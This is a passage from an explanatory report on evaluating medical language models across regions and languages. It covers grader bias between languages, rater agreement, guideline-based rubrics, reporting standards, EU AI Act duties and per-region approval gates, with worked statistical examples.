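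The 10,000 patient questions in *AfriMed-QA* were produced in the opposite way, starting from a list of 472 conditions and complaints. Olatunji and colleagues drew up the list, turned its entries into short scenarios and asked contributors what they would want to know. In one scenario, a roommate has stomach pain and thinks it's an ulcer. This method is good for covering known diseases, but it would miss a healthy woman's question about avocados. It would also miss changes in what people ask. Jacaranda's staff, for example, have noticed that reports of headaches, swelling and dehydration seem to rise during extreme heat.

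The messages sent to a service like this are the best source of test cases. The system flags about 7% of them as possibly urgent and sends these straight to a nurse. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a researcher on AI policy, asked NPR what happens when a woman describes something urgent and the system treats it as routine. The 7% figure doesn't cover such cases, because it includes only the messages the system flagged.

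Nurses could estimate how many emergencies the system misses by reading a random sample of the messages it doesn't flag. If they read 2,995 and found no emergency, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged messages is an emergency. That sample is about a fifth of one day's unflagged messages, or some 170 for each of Jacaranda's 18 nurses. A rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about 14 missed emergencies a day, so Jacaranda might want a larger sample.

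### Whether test scores predict results in clinics

GPT-4o answered 87% of the Kenyan expert questions in *AfriMed-QA* correctly and averaged 4.48 out of 5 in the Rwandan study, but it did not clearly improve patients' health in Penda's clinics. This doesn't prove that the tests were misleading, because they scored the model's own answers, whereas the trial measured how much the model added to the work of clinicians whose patients recovered without a treatment failure 98% of the time anyway. The clinicians also fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 red warnings that the physicians reviewed.

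None of these studies can show whether a model with a higher test score would do better in a clinic. Finding out would require trying several models with different scores in comparable clinics, and Penda used only GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues note in their safety review that experts disagree on whether tests of this kind guarantee anything about performance in practice.

It is also unclear how well physicians' ratings of the notes predict patient outcomes. In both the trial and the earlier rollout, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the effect on treatment failure remained uncertain. The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1% of patients. If failures fell by only 13% in relative terms, in line with the fall in treatment errors, a trial with the same statistical settings would need roughly 130,000 patients to detect the change.

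A cheaper approach is to run several models on the same visits without showing clinicians the output. Penda already did this with one model during its rollout of AI Consult, which read the notes of clinicians in the control group and recorded its warnings without displaying them. Across both groups, Korom and colleagues found that physicians rated the diagnosis as wrong in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. With several models, researchers could check whether the one with the best test score also catches the most errors. They would need more than two or three, because with three models the ranking by test score would match the ranking by errors caught one time in six by chance.

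*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record and transcribe community health workers' consultations in two districts of Rwanda and assess how much language models could help with the workers' decisions. The recordings would capture what patients say, which a worker's written summary may leave out. But neither silent testing nor recordings can show whether health workers would take a model's advice, so a health service would still have to test that in its own clinics.

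## Checking who or what grades the answers

A test can use well-chosen local cases and still mislead a health service about its region, because the score also depends on who or what judges the answers. Graders sometimes fail safe answers and pass unsafe ones, so

apparent safety = true safety × share of safe answers passed + (1 − true safety) × share of unsafe answers passed

In the invented example, the model is safe in 97% of region A's cases and 60% of region B's. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes in A but reads B's language poorly and passes half of the unsafe answers there. B then appears to be 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80% safe, and the measured gap between the regions shrinks by more than half. Grading errors can also create a gap. If the model were 97% safe in both regions and the grader failed a tenth of the safe answers in B, B would appear to be only about 87% safe.

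### When the grader changes with the language

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, the paper that introduced GlobMed, includes a small experiment with open-ended questions. The researchers put 30 HealthBench cases into six languages and collected answers from two models released in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.5 graded the English answers. In each of the other languages, two medical experts graded every answer independently, and the researchers averaged their scores.

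| Language | Graded by | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.4355 | 0.5110 |
| French | Two experts | 0.5241 | 0.6592 |
| Korean | Two experts | 0.6940 | 0.7160 |
| Japanese | Two experts | 0.6172 | 0.7190 |
| Swahili | Two experts | 0.6805 | 0.6598 |
| Yoruba | Two experts | 0.5399 | 0.6076 |

Both models score lowest in English. Taken at face value, the scores mean Gemini gives far better medical advice in Swahili than in English, which is hard to believe. On the multiple-choice and reasoning questions in the same paper, nearly all of the 56 models did clearly worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English.

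The paper concludes from this table that "cross-lingual performance disparities persisted" in more realistic questions. It does not mention that the disparity now runs in the opposite direction, and it lists the small number of questions as a limitation but not the change of grader. If each score reflects the quality of the answers plus the leniency of the grader, then

Swahili score − English score = difference in quality + difference in leniency

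Lenient grading could explain Gemini's entire gap of 0.245, and its Swahili answers could even be worse than its English ones. The table can't separate grading differences from differences in answer quality, because GPT-5.5 graded the English answers and human experts graded the rest. Comparisons among the other five languages are doubtful too, since each language had its own pair of experts.

The table is more useful for comparing the two models within one language, where the graders were the same. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher in five of the six languages, although with 30 cases the smaller differences may be due to chance.

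Graders could plausibly differ a lot in leniency. In *HealMed*, medical experts and a model grader scored the same 45 answers in each of three languages on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Language | Overall, experts | Overall, model grader | Safety, experts | Safety, model grader | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 4.69 | 4.20 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 4.87 | 4.27 | 0.11 |
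| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 4.36 | 4.22 | 0.77 |

(The concordance coefficient is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.)

On average, the model grader scored Japanese answers 0.76 points lower than the experts did, about a fifth of the whole scale, but its scores for Thai answers were almost the same as theirs. The researchers picked questions that covered a range of scores, so the averages don't show which language the models handle best. They do show that the choice of grader affects the comparison between languages. The model grader rated the three sets of answers about equally, while the experts rated the Japanese set 0.84 points above the Thai one.

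The model grader may have missed a real difference between the languages. But different experts graded each language, so the Japanese experts may just have been more generous. Finding out would require at least some people to grade answers in more than one language.

### Model graders outside English

Using one model to grade every language keeps the grader constant, but it may grade more accurately in some languages than in others. Researchers often don't check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model graders in such settings. Twenty-three compared the grader with people or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where a check was most needed. One team built a grader for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Three papers used model graders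 on answers in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba, with no human check.

It is hard to predict whether a model will grade too generously or too harshly. The same review describes research in which GPT-4 was too generous, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language-tutoring answers in ten African languages, found that native speakers mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did.

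Some graders also use too little of the scale. In Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, native speakers' average scores ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while model graders' averages ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, according to *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026). Such graders can make a dangerous model look only slightly worse than a good one.

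The best evidence for model graders comes from *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation. A panel of three models agreed with human raters at least as closely in low-resource languages as in others. But the panel's scores were about 0.3 points too low in the higher-resource languages and about right in the low-resource ones. *M-GATE* correctly points out that this error doesn't affect the ranking of models, because the same panel graded them all. It does affect comparisons between languages. If a model's answers were really 0.3 points worse in a low-resource language than in a higher-resource one, the panel would give both about the same score.

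*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) sets a good example for medical tests by reporting, separately for English and Chinese, how often its grader, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with trained annotators. They gave the same verdict on 95% of 3,864 rubric items, and on at least 91% in every category in both languages. All the answers came from one model, so the grader might do worse on another model's answers.

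A model can also grade Japanese medical answers well, despite the result in *HealMed*. Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians judge whether answers met the criteria in their localized test, then settled the disagreements to get a reference set of 997 verdicts. The best of nine grader setups, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with this set with a kappa of 0.70. (A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.)

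The result was probably better in part because the grader made yes-or-no decisions about specific criteria instead of giving general marks out of five. The experts in *HealMed* also gave nearly all the Japanese answers high marks, which left little variation for the model grader to match.

A model that gives better medical answers can still be a worse grader. GPT-6.1-Sol gave much better medical answers than Qwen on the same test, but its case scores differed from the physicians' reference scores by an average of 0.261, compared with 0.144 for Qwen. Letting Qwen reason before each verdict made its grading slightly worse.

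### Disagreement between human graders

Human grades are also imperfect. The Japanese physicians agreed with each other on only 75.6% of 911 verdicts, a kappa of 0.51. All nine model setups matched the reference set better than the physicians matched each other, but this doesn't mean that the models grade better than doctors. Two physicians who are each right 86% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on only about 76% of verdicts (0.86² + 0.14²). The best model scored 0.85 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, so it was probably about as accurate as one physician.

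The Hausa study by Oladimeji and colleagues shows how a vague definition can cause more serious disagreement. Its two raters had a kappa of 0.70 for correctness but only 0.22 for whether an answer was harmful. The harm kappa is low even though they gave the same harm label to 106 of the 128 answers (82.8%), because they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Chance agreement was this high because the raters called few answers harmful. The published figures imply about 26 for one rater and only four or five for the other.

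Most of the 22 disputed answers were evasive or written in broken Hausa. One rater counted an answer as harmful only if it contained dangerous advice, while the other also counted answers that failed to tell someone in an emergency to get help. Both definitions are reasonable, and the rubric didn't specify which to use.

Oladimeji and colleagues then adopted a rule that an answer to a question about an emergency is harmful if it fails to convey the urgent action needed, even if it is unintelligible. Unintelligible answers to other questions don't count as harmful. Under this rule, the small models' harm rate in Hausa fell from 38% to 25%. It would have been under 10% by the stricter rater's labels alone.

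The test had only three emergency questions in Hausa, so the six models gave at most 18 replies to them. At least four of the disputed answers must therefore have been about something else, so the paper is wrong to describe nearly all of them as replies to emergencies. Removing the harm label from non-emergency answers probably explains the fall.

The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the rule after seeing the disagreement, and that applying it to the same answers is not a second test of reliability. A second test would require new raters to apply the rule independently to new answers.

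The definition of harm also affects the gap between languages, because the small models produced far more unintelligible answers in Hausa than in English. Reporting dangerous advice and missing emergency advice separately would be clearer, because a health service might withdraw a model that gives dangerous advice but address missing emergency advice by adding an automatic message with the local emergency number.

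### Rubrics based on doctors' opinions

Even careful graders will misjudge answers for a region if the rubric contains another country's rules. Localizing the Japanese test reversed many verdicts, and some of the corrected errors were unfair penalties. Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with both rubrics, and the answers triggered penalties 7.1 percentage points less often under the criteria adapted to Japan. A foreign rule can also lead graders to miss a danger, as HealthBench's criterion on unsupervised steroid use did.

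In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's developers based its rubrics on physicians' opinions rather than the strongest clinical evidence, so the rubrics may turn regional habits and individual doctors' preferences into scoring rules. Mutisya and colleagues think this matters most in poorer countries, where guidelines often differ from those the physicians had in mind.

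One proposal is to link each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline. Criteria with stronger evidence would count for more, based on GRADE, a standard system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Graders could override a criterion when the context requires it, which might help when, for example, a clinic has run out of the recommended drug.

*GAPS* (2025) makes a similar criticism of HealthBench and generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical criterion to a record that gives, where applicable, the guideline's issuer, year, version and region, along with the relevant passage. When a guideline changes, the benchmark's developers can find the affected criteria and recheck them.

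The critique is convincing about the need to give sources for grading criteria. A Kenyan doctor who disagrees with a criterion can then check whether it comes from Kenya's guidelines, American guidelines or somebody's habit. But guidelines can't entirely replace judgment.

Some guidelines are old, so a model could lose points for recommending a newer and better treatment. Recording a guideline's year makes this easier to notice but doesn't supply a better guideline. For the many questions without a guideline, the evidence-traceable test uses professional consensus statements or textbooks. A textbook may come from another country, so answers could again be graded against that country's standards.

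Opinion is less of a problem for criteria about communication. Only 8 of the 75 communication criteria in the Japanese test clearly needed adapting to Japan, compared with 109 of the 301 accuracy criteria.

Guidelines also conflict. Oladimeji and colleagues followed Nigeria's guidelines wherever these differed from international ones. This is a sensible default for a Nigerian clinic, whose staff are supposed to follow the national guidelines. Giving more weight to stronger evidence instead could favor guidelines from countries that can afford more research, which would work against the aim of making rubrics local.

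The Hausa study also shows that linking a rubric to guidelines doesn't guarantee agreement. The researchers listed prohibited statements for each question, which made some dangerous advice easy to identify, but the raters still had to decide what to do with a reply that nobody could understand.

### A procedure for grading

The following steps would prevent or reveal most of these problems.

1. Before grading, record the source, country and year of every medical criterion. Define harm in writing, and decide how to score answers that are missing, unintelligible or in the wrong language. Try the rules on a few practice answers, and revise them before the real grading starts.

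2. Use the same graders for every language in a comparison. This could mean one model grader or a group of bilingual clinicians. If nobody can read all the languages, ask each group of clinicians to grade a shared set of English answers as well, which shows whether some groups are more lenient.

3. Have two local clinicians independently grade a random sample of answers in each language, without seeing each other's verdicts or the model grader's. At the $9.17 per assessment that the Rwandan study paid, grading 97 answers twice would cost about $1,800. For a small group of patients, the clinicians can grade every answer.

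4. For each language, report how often the clinicians agreed with each other and with the model grader, along with kappa and the number of answers in the sample. Also report whether the model's scores were too high or too low on average, and how many of the answers it passed were unsafe according to the clinicians.

5. Use the clinicians' sample to correct the model grader's results. Suppose the model grader passes 80% of 1,000 answers from region B. The clinicians regrade 50 of them and find that 30 of the 40 passes are safe, as are none of the 10 failures. The corrected estimate is 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 0% = 60%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The 50 clinician grades alone would give a margin of about 14 points, so a poor model grader adds little information even when it grades 20 times as many answers.

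Regrading the answers with a second model is an easy additional check. Hisada and colleagues did this for nine models with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the average effect of localization barely changed (0.035 instead of 0.036). But two models may make the same error in interpreting a Hausa sentence, so a second model grader can't replace the local clinicians.

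## Reporting coverage and deciding where a model may be used

A health ministry usually sees a published report, not the cases and grades behind it. If the report gives only an average score of 95.15%, an official in Kano can't tell whether any of the patients were Nigerian. A useful report also describes the patients in the test, gives the results for each group and lists the groups the test left out. The ministry then needs a rule for deciding from those results where the model may be used.

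### Three reporting standards

Researchers who follow CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting randomized trials, describe the people who enrolled, but they don't have to prove that the treatment would work less well for anyone else. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* proposes a similar rule for health AI. Every test set would come with a "query profile" that summarizes what its queries contain, based on labels for each query.

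Those labels include age group, language and region, but the proposed summary leaves out all three. Its five headings are clinical topics, what users want to know, how much context they give, clinical complexity, and the use of data such as laboratory results. A developer could complete the summary without revealing that the test has no queries in Hausa and none about newborns. The omission is odd because the same paper criticizes existing test sets for neglecting some groups of patients. It would be easy to fix, since the labels already exist.

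The STANDING Together recommendations call for much more information about the patients. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents all 29 of them, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them to build or test AI. Creators should describe where the data came from, including the type of clinic, its location and how its health system works, and list any groups known to be missing and explain why. For example, a questionnaire in only one language may exclude some patients.

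Developers who use the data should decide in advance which groups might be at risk, then report results for each one with a margin of error. They should also report any group they have no data for as a coverage gap.

The recommendations came from several rounds of voting, which began with 194 people from 25 countries. Removing a proposal in the online votes required at least 75% of voters to agree, and they removed none. A smaller meeting later dropped three proposals. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired voters may have accepted most proposals without much thought. The broad support is therefore weaker evidence for the recommendations than it looks, although they are sensible.

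The third standard, TRIPOD-LLM, is a checklist for research papers about language models in health care. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to name the target population, describe the languages and countries of origin in their data, and give the model's exact version. Researchers should also report the qualifications of anyone who graded the model's answers and how often the graders agreed. These details would help a reader notice when a comparison between languages used different graders for each one.

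However, the item on results covers only performance on the measures chosen in advance, with no breakdown by patient group. Another item calls for patients' characteristics at each site, but only in studies that use patient records, so researchers could skip it if their test consists of cases that doctors invented.

| | Query profile | STANDING Together | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | A label for each query, but no heading in the summary | Location and health system behind the data, and areas left out | Countries of origin |
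| Language | A label for each query, but no heading in the summary | Patients' languages where relevant, and exclusion caused by language | Languages in the data |
| Patient groups | A label for age, but no heading in the summary | Groups present and groups missing, with reasons | Target population, plus characteristics at each site for patient records |
| Results for each group | Not requested | Requested, with margins of error | Not explicitly requested |

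STANDING Together is the best starting point for reporting coverage, and TRIPOD-LLM adds detail about the model and the graders. Both are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them.

More detail can also create a privacy problem. If a test has 50 real patients from one small town, a table that splits them by age, religion and disease might identify somebody. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing totals for whole groups where details about individuals could put people at risk.

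### What the law requires

In the European Union, part of this will become a legal duty. Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data that developers use to train and test "high-risk" AI systems. Paragraph 4, in the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires the data to take into account what is particular to "the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the developer intends people to use the system. Paragraph 3 requires the data to be "sufficiently representative", and paragraph 2 requires developers to identify gaps that prevent them from complying with the Act and work out how to address those gaps.

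Suppose a company sells a tool that recommends scans for suspected strokes in Lille. A test set drawn entirely from American hospitals, which usually choose a different first scan than French ones do, would be hard to defend under paragraph 4. The company could keep the American cases and add French ones, because the Act allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements.

The duty applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". A developer can therefore reduce it by narrowing that purpose, for example by selling the tool only for use in France. This is reasonable if hospitals elsewhere follow the restriction.

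A health model can count as high-risk in two main ways. The first is through product safety law, which covers medical devices. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, a report on draft guidance from 2026, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. Much of the software sold for diagnosis or treatment fits this description.

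The second route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. It includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and some that decide who is eligible for public health services. Small differences in what a system does can change its classification. In one example from the European Commission, a public system that checks whether someone qualifies for a mammogram and then invites them is high-risk, whereas one that only identifies people in need of preventive care generally is not.

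*Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that under the draft guidance one high-risk module can make a whole system high-risk. A hospital chatbot that mostly books appointments could be high-risk because one of its modules triages emergency patients. But a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside both routes to high-risk classification if its developer doesn't offer it for medical use, even though patients ask it about chest pain.

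None of these duties applies yet, because a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law may change again for medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new power for the European Commission to limit the AI Act in industries whose own laws already have equivalent AI rules.

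Article 10 of the Act also sets no minimum number of cases for data to count as "sufficiently representative". Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Regulators elsewhere have set out the same general aim. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, its British counterpart and Health Canada published joint principles for medical devices that use machine learning, including that datasets should represent the device's intended patients. Alderman and colleagues report that the World Health Organization and regulators in several other places have also called for inclusive, representative data. But these statements lack detail about what is good enough, and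 regulators told the STANDING Together team that they found it hard to know what standard to set.

A health ministry therefore can't assume that a model on the market has passed a test for its region. It has to set its own standard, and how the rule is written matters as much as the score it requires.

### Averages and gates

Suppose a ministry requires a model to be safe in at least 95% of cases. In the invented example, the model is safe in 97% of region A's cases and 60% of region B's, and its published average is 95.15%. If the ministry applies its rule to that average, it will approve the model for both regions, and it would do so even if the figure for region B were as low as 57%.

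Reweighting by population gives 82.2%, so the ministry would reject the model everywhere, including in A. The first decision exposes patients in B to a dangerous model, and the second denies patients in A a model that meets the ministry's standard there. Any rule based on an average lets results in one region change the decision for another.

A gate requires each stratum to pass separately. To allow for chance, the ministry can compare the 95% interval for each region, instead of the score alone, with its requirement:

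- The region passes if the whole interval is at or above 95%.
- It fails if the whole interval is below 95%.
- Otherwise the result is undecided, and the ministry needs more cases.

Region A passes because its interval runs from 95.7% to 97.9%, and Region B fails because its interval runs from 46% to 72%. If the model were safe in all 50 cases from a third region, that region's interval would be about 93% to 100%, and the result would be undecided. An average has no "undecided" result, so it includes a region with too little evidence in the same way as any other.

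The same idea can apply to the steps in a service. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes "non-compensatory safety gates" for voice assistants, meaning that success in one area can't make up for failure in another. The proposal has six areas:

1. recognizing speech that matters medically
2. preserving the patient's meaning
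3. fitting the advice to local care
4. recognizing danger and reaching a person who can realistically help
5. making sure the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it
6. overall governance

Before testing, evaluators would define the intended use and have clinicians decide which failures are critical.

Hussein illustrates this with a voice assistant checking on a hypothetical Somali-speaking patient after an operation. If the assistant misses a warning sign, that failure could block its use despite a good average score. This seems right for a critical failure, since a hundred correct answers about changing a bandage don't help a patient whose infection the assistant overlooks. But Hussein calls the framework "an untested conceptual proposal". It sets no universal numerical thresholds, and nobody has yet shown that using it improves patients' health.

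### What a gate costs

Gates can require a lot of cases. Showing with 95% confidence that a model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time takes 299 cases with no harmful answer, by the calculation for small groups given earlier. With 20 strata, that comes to

20 × 299 = 5,980 cases

The roughly 5,980 cases needed would be more than HealthBench contains. The plan for the localized Japanese test allows one hour of doctors' time per case. At that rate, preparing the cases would take about 5,980 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one doctor. Having two experts grade every answer at the Rwandan study's price would cost about another $110,000 for each model. Later models could be tested on the same cases if developers didn't train on them, but someone would have to grade the new answers.

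A gate this strict also rejects good models. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.1% in every stratum, a tenth of the limit. It has a 74% chance of giving no harmful answers in 299 cases (0.999²⁹⁹), but only about a one in 400 chance of doing so in all 20 strata (0.999⁵⁹⁸⁰).

A ministry can reduce this problem by approving the model stratum by stratum, so that one unlucky result doesn't block it everywhere. It can also test more cases and allow at most one harmful answer per stratum. With 473 cases per stratum, the same model would pass in each one about 92% of the time, but the total would rise to 9,460 cases.

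Gates don't eliminate false approvals. If the true rate of harm were exactly 1% in all 20 strata, about one stratum would pass by luck, so checks must continue after approval.

The solution that needs the fewest test cases is to reserve the 1% limit for uses where a mistake could kill. For less dangerous tasks, such as explaining a leaflet, a 5% limit might be enough. That takes 59 cases with no failures in each stratum, or 1,180 for all 20.

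### The cost of withholding a model

The main objection to strict gates is that they may withhold help from people with the fewest alternatives, such as a parent with nobody to ask about a sick child. Places with few clinicians also tend to have few people who can write test cases, so approval there is likely to take longest.

Some evidence suggests that this demand is real. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* cites a survey in which about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information. Uninsured people were disproportionately likely to do so, often because they had trouble reaching or affording care. If an official service is unavailable, many people will probably ask a general-purpose chatbot, which may not have passed any local test.

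Whether a delay does more harm than good depends on what would happen without the model:

harm prevented = patients × (share harmed without the model − share harmed with it)

Suppose 10,000 children in a district have a fever each year, and 8% come to serious harm without the model. If the model would reduce that rate to 5%, waiting a year for more test cases would lead to 300 avoidable cases of serious harm. If it would raise the rate to 10%, approving it immediately would cause 200 extra cases in a year. A test set measures how often the model's answers are unsafe. It can't measure the rate of harm with or without the model, because it doesn't show how many patients act on the answers or what they would have done otherwise.

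So the objection is a good reason to compare a model with the care people actually have, rather than with a perfect doctor. Testing is still necessary, because people with no clinician to consult also have nobody to catch the model's mistakes. A service can often provide some help while it collects the missing evidence.

**Staged use.** The service can first run the model silently, then let clinicians see its answers, and later offer it directly to patients. *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025), a BMJ blog post, cites research in *Nature Medicine* as recommending "constrained deployment" of this general kind, and supports the approach. The early stages also supply test cases. A clinic with 50 consultations a day would collect 299 in six days, although grading them would take longer and patients from a rare group might not appear for months.

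A nurse or doctor can supervise the model by checking its answers before patients act on them. Supervision is least practical where the objection is strongest, because supervisors are scarce there too. One solution is to send only the riskiest messages to nurses in another town. At PROMPTS, the Kenyan pregnancy service, roughly 60 messages a day per nurse are flagged as possibly urgent. But supervisors miss things, as Penda Health's clinicians did with the first version of AI Consult, so a model that often fails is unsuitable even for supervised use.

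A service can carry a "not tested here" label, stating plainly that its test included no patients from a region or no messages in a language. The label costs almost nothing, and officials and clinicians can use it to decide how closely to check the model's answers. It is less useful to a frightened parent, who may not know what to do with the information, so it should also list the danger signs that mean a child needs a clinic immediately, whatever the model's answer.

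The label "not tested" should not apply to a region where the model has failed. In region B, the evidence shows that about two answers in five are unsafe, and the label would hide this.

On balance, a strict approval requirement makes sense when patients will use a model on their own to decide, for example, whether a newborn needs a hospital. When a model has no local results but has done well in similar places, a ministry can reasonably begin with supervised, low-risk use. Alderman and colleagues recommend that before introducing a system, developers write down how they will monitor and reduce the risk to any group for which the evidence is uncertain. This plan should also state what result would end the trial, because a service is hard to withdraw once people depend on it.

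### A model report

The following report is for the invented two-region test, in the version where half of B's patients live in towns, half live in the countryside, and all 50 of B's cases come from the towns.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version; runs over the internet; no access to local guidelines |
| Intended use | Advising nurses, who check each answer and make the decision |
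| Target population | 60% of patients in region A, 20% in B's towns, 20% in B's countryside |
| Test cases | 1,000 separate cases: 950 from A, 50 from B's towns, none from B's countryside |
| Grading | Two local clinicians per region, using that region's guidelines |
| Safe answers in A | 97% (95% interval 95.7% to 97.9%) |
| Safe answers in B's towns | 60% (95% interval 46% to 72%) |
| Safe answers in B's countryside | Unknown |
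| Average over test cases | 95.15%; does not represent the target population |
| Average over target population | Between 70.2% and 90.2%, before sampling error |
| Population in strata with at least 97 cases | 60% |
| Requirement, set before testing | Whole 95% interval at or above 95% in each stratum |
| Decision for A | Passed; approved for the intended use |
| Decision for B's towns | Failed; do not use |
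| Decision for B's countryside | Not tested here; do not use for patient care, but run silently to collect cases |
| Test again when | The model, its instructions or the local guidelines change |

A real report would also give the rate of agreement between the two clinicians in each region, along with results by age group and language.

The average over the target population is given as a worst-case range. Its lower limit is 0.60 × 97% + 0.20 × 60% = 70.2%, which is the average if every answer in B's countryside is unsafe. The reweighted figure of 82.2% is correct only if the model is as safe in B's countryside as in B's towns.

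Approval for A is limited to supervised use because a 97% safety rate means about three unsafe answers in every 100, which is above the stricter 1% limit for patients using the model alone.

Many people will read only the headline of such a report, and "95.15% safe" would mislead them. Adding one sentence to the headline is enough to fix this: "The model was safe in 97% of cases in region A and 60% of cases in the towns of region B, and it was not tested in region B's countryside."
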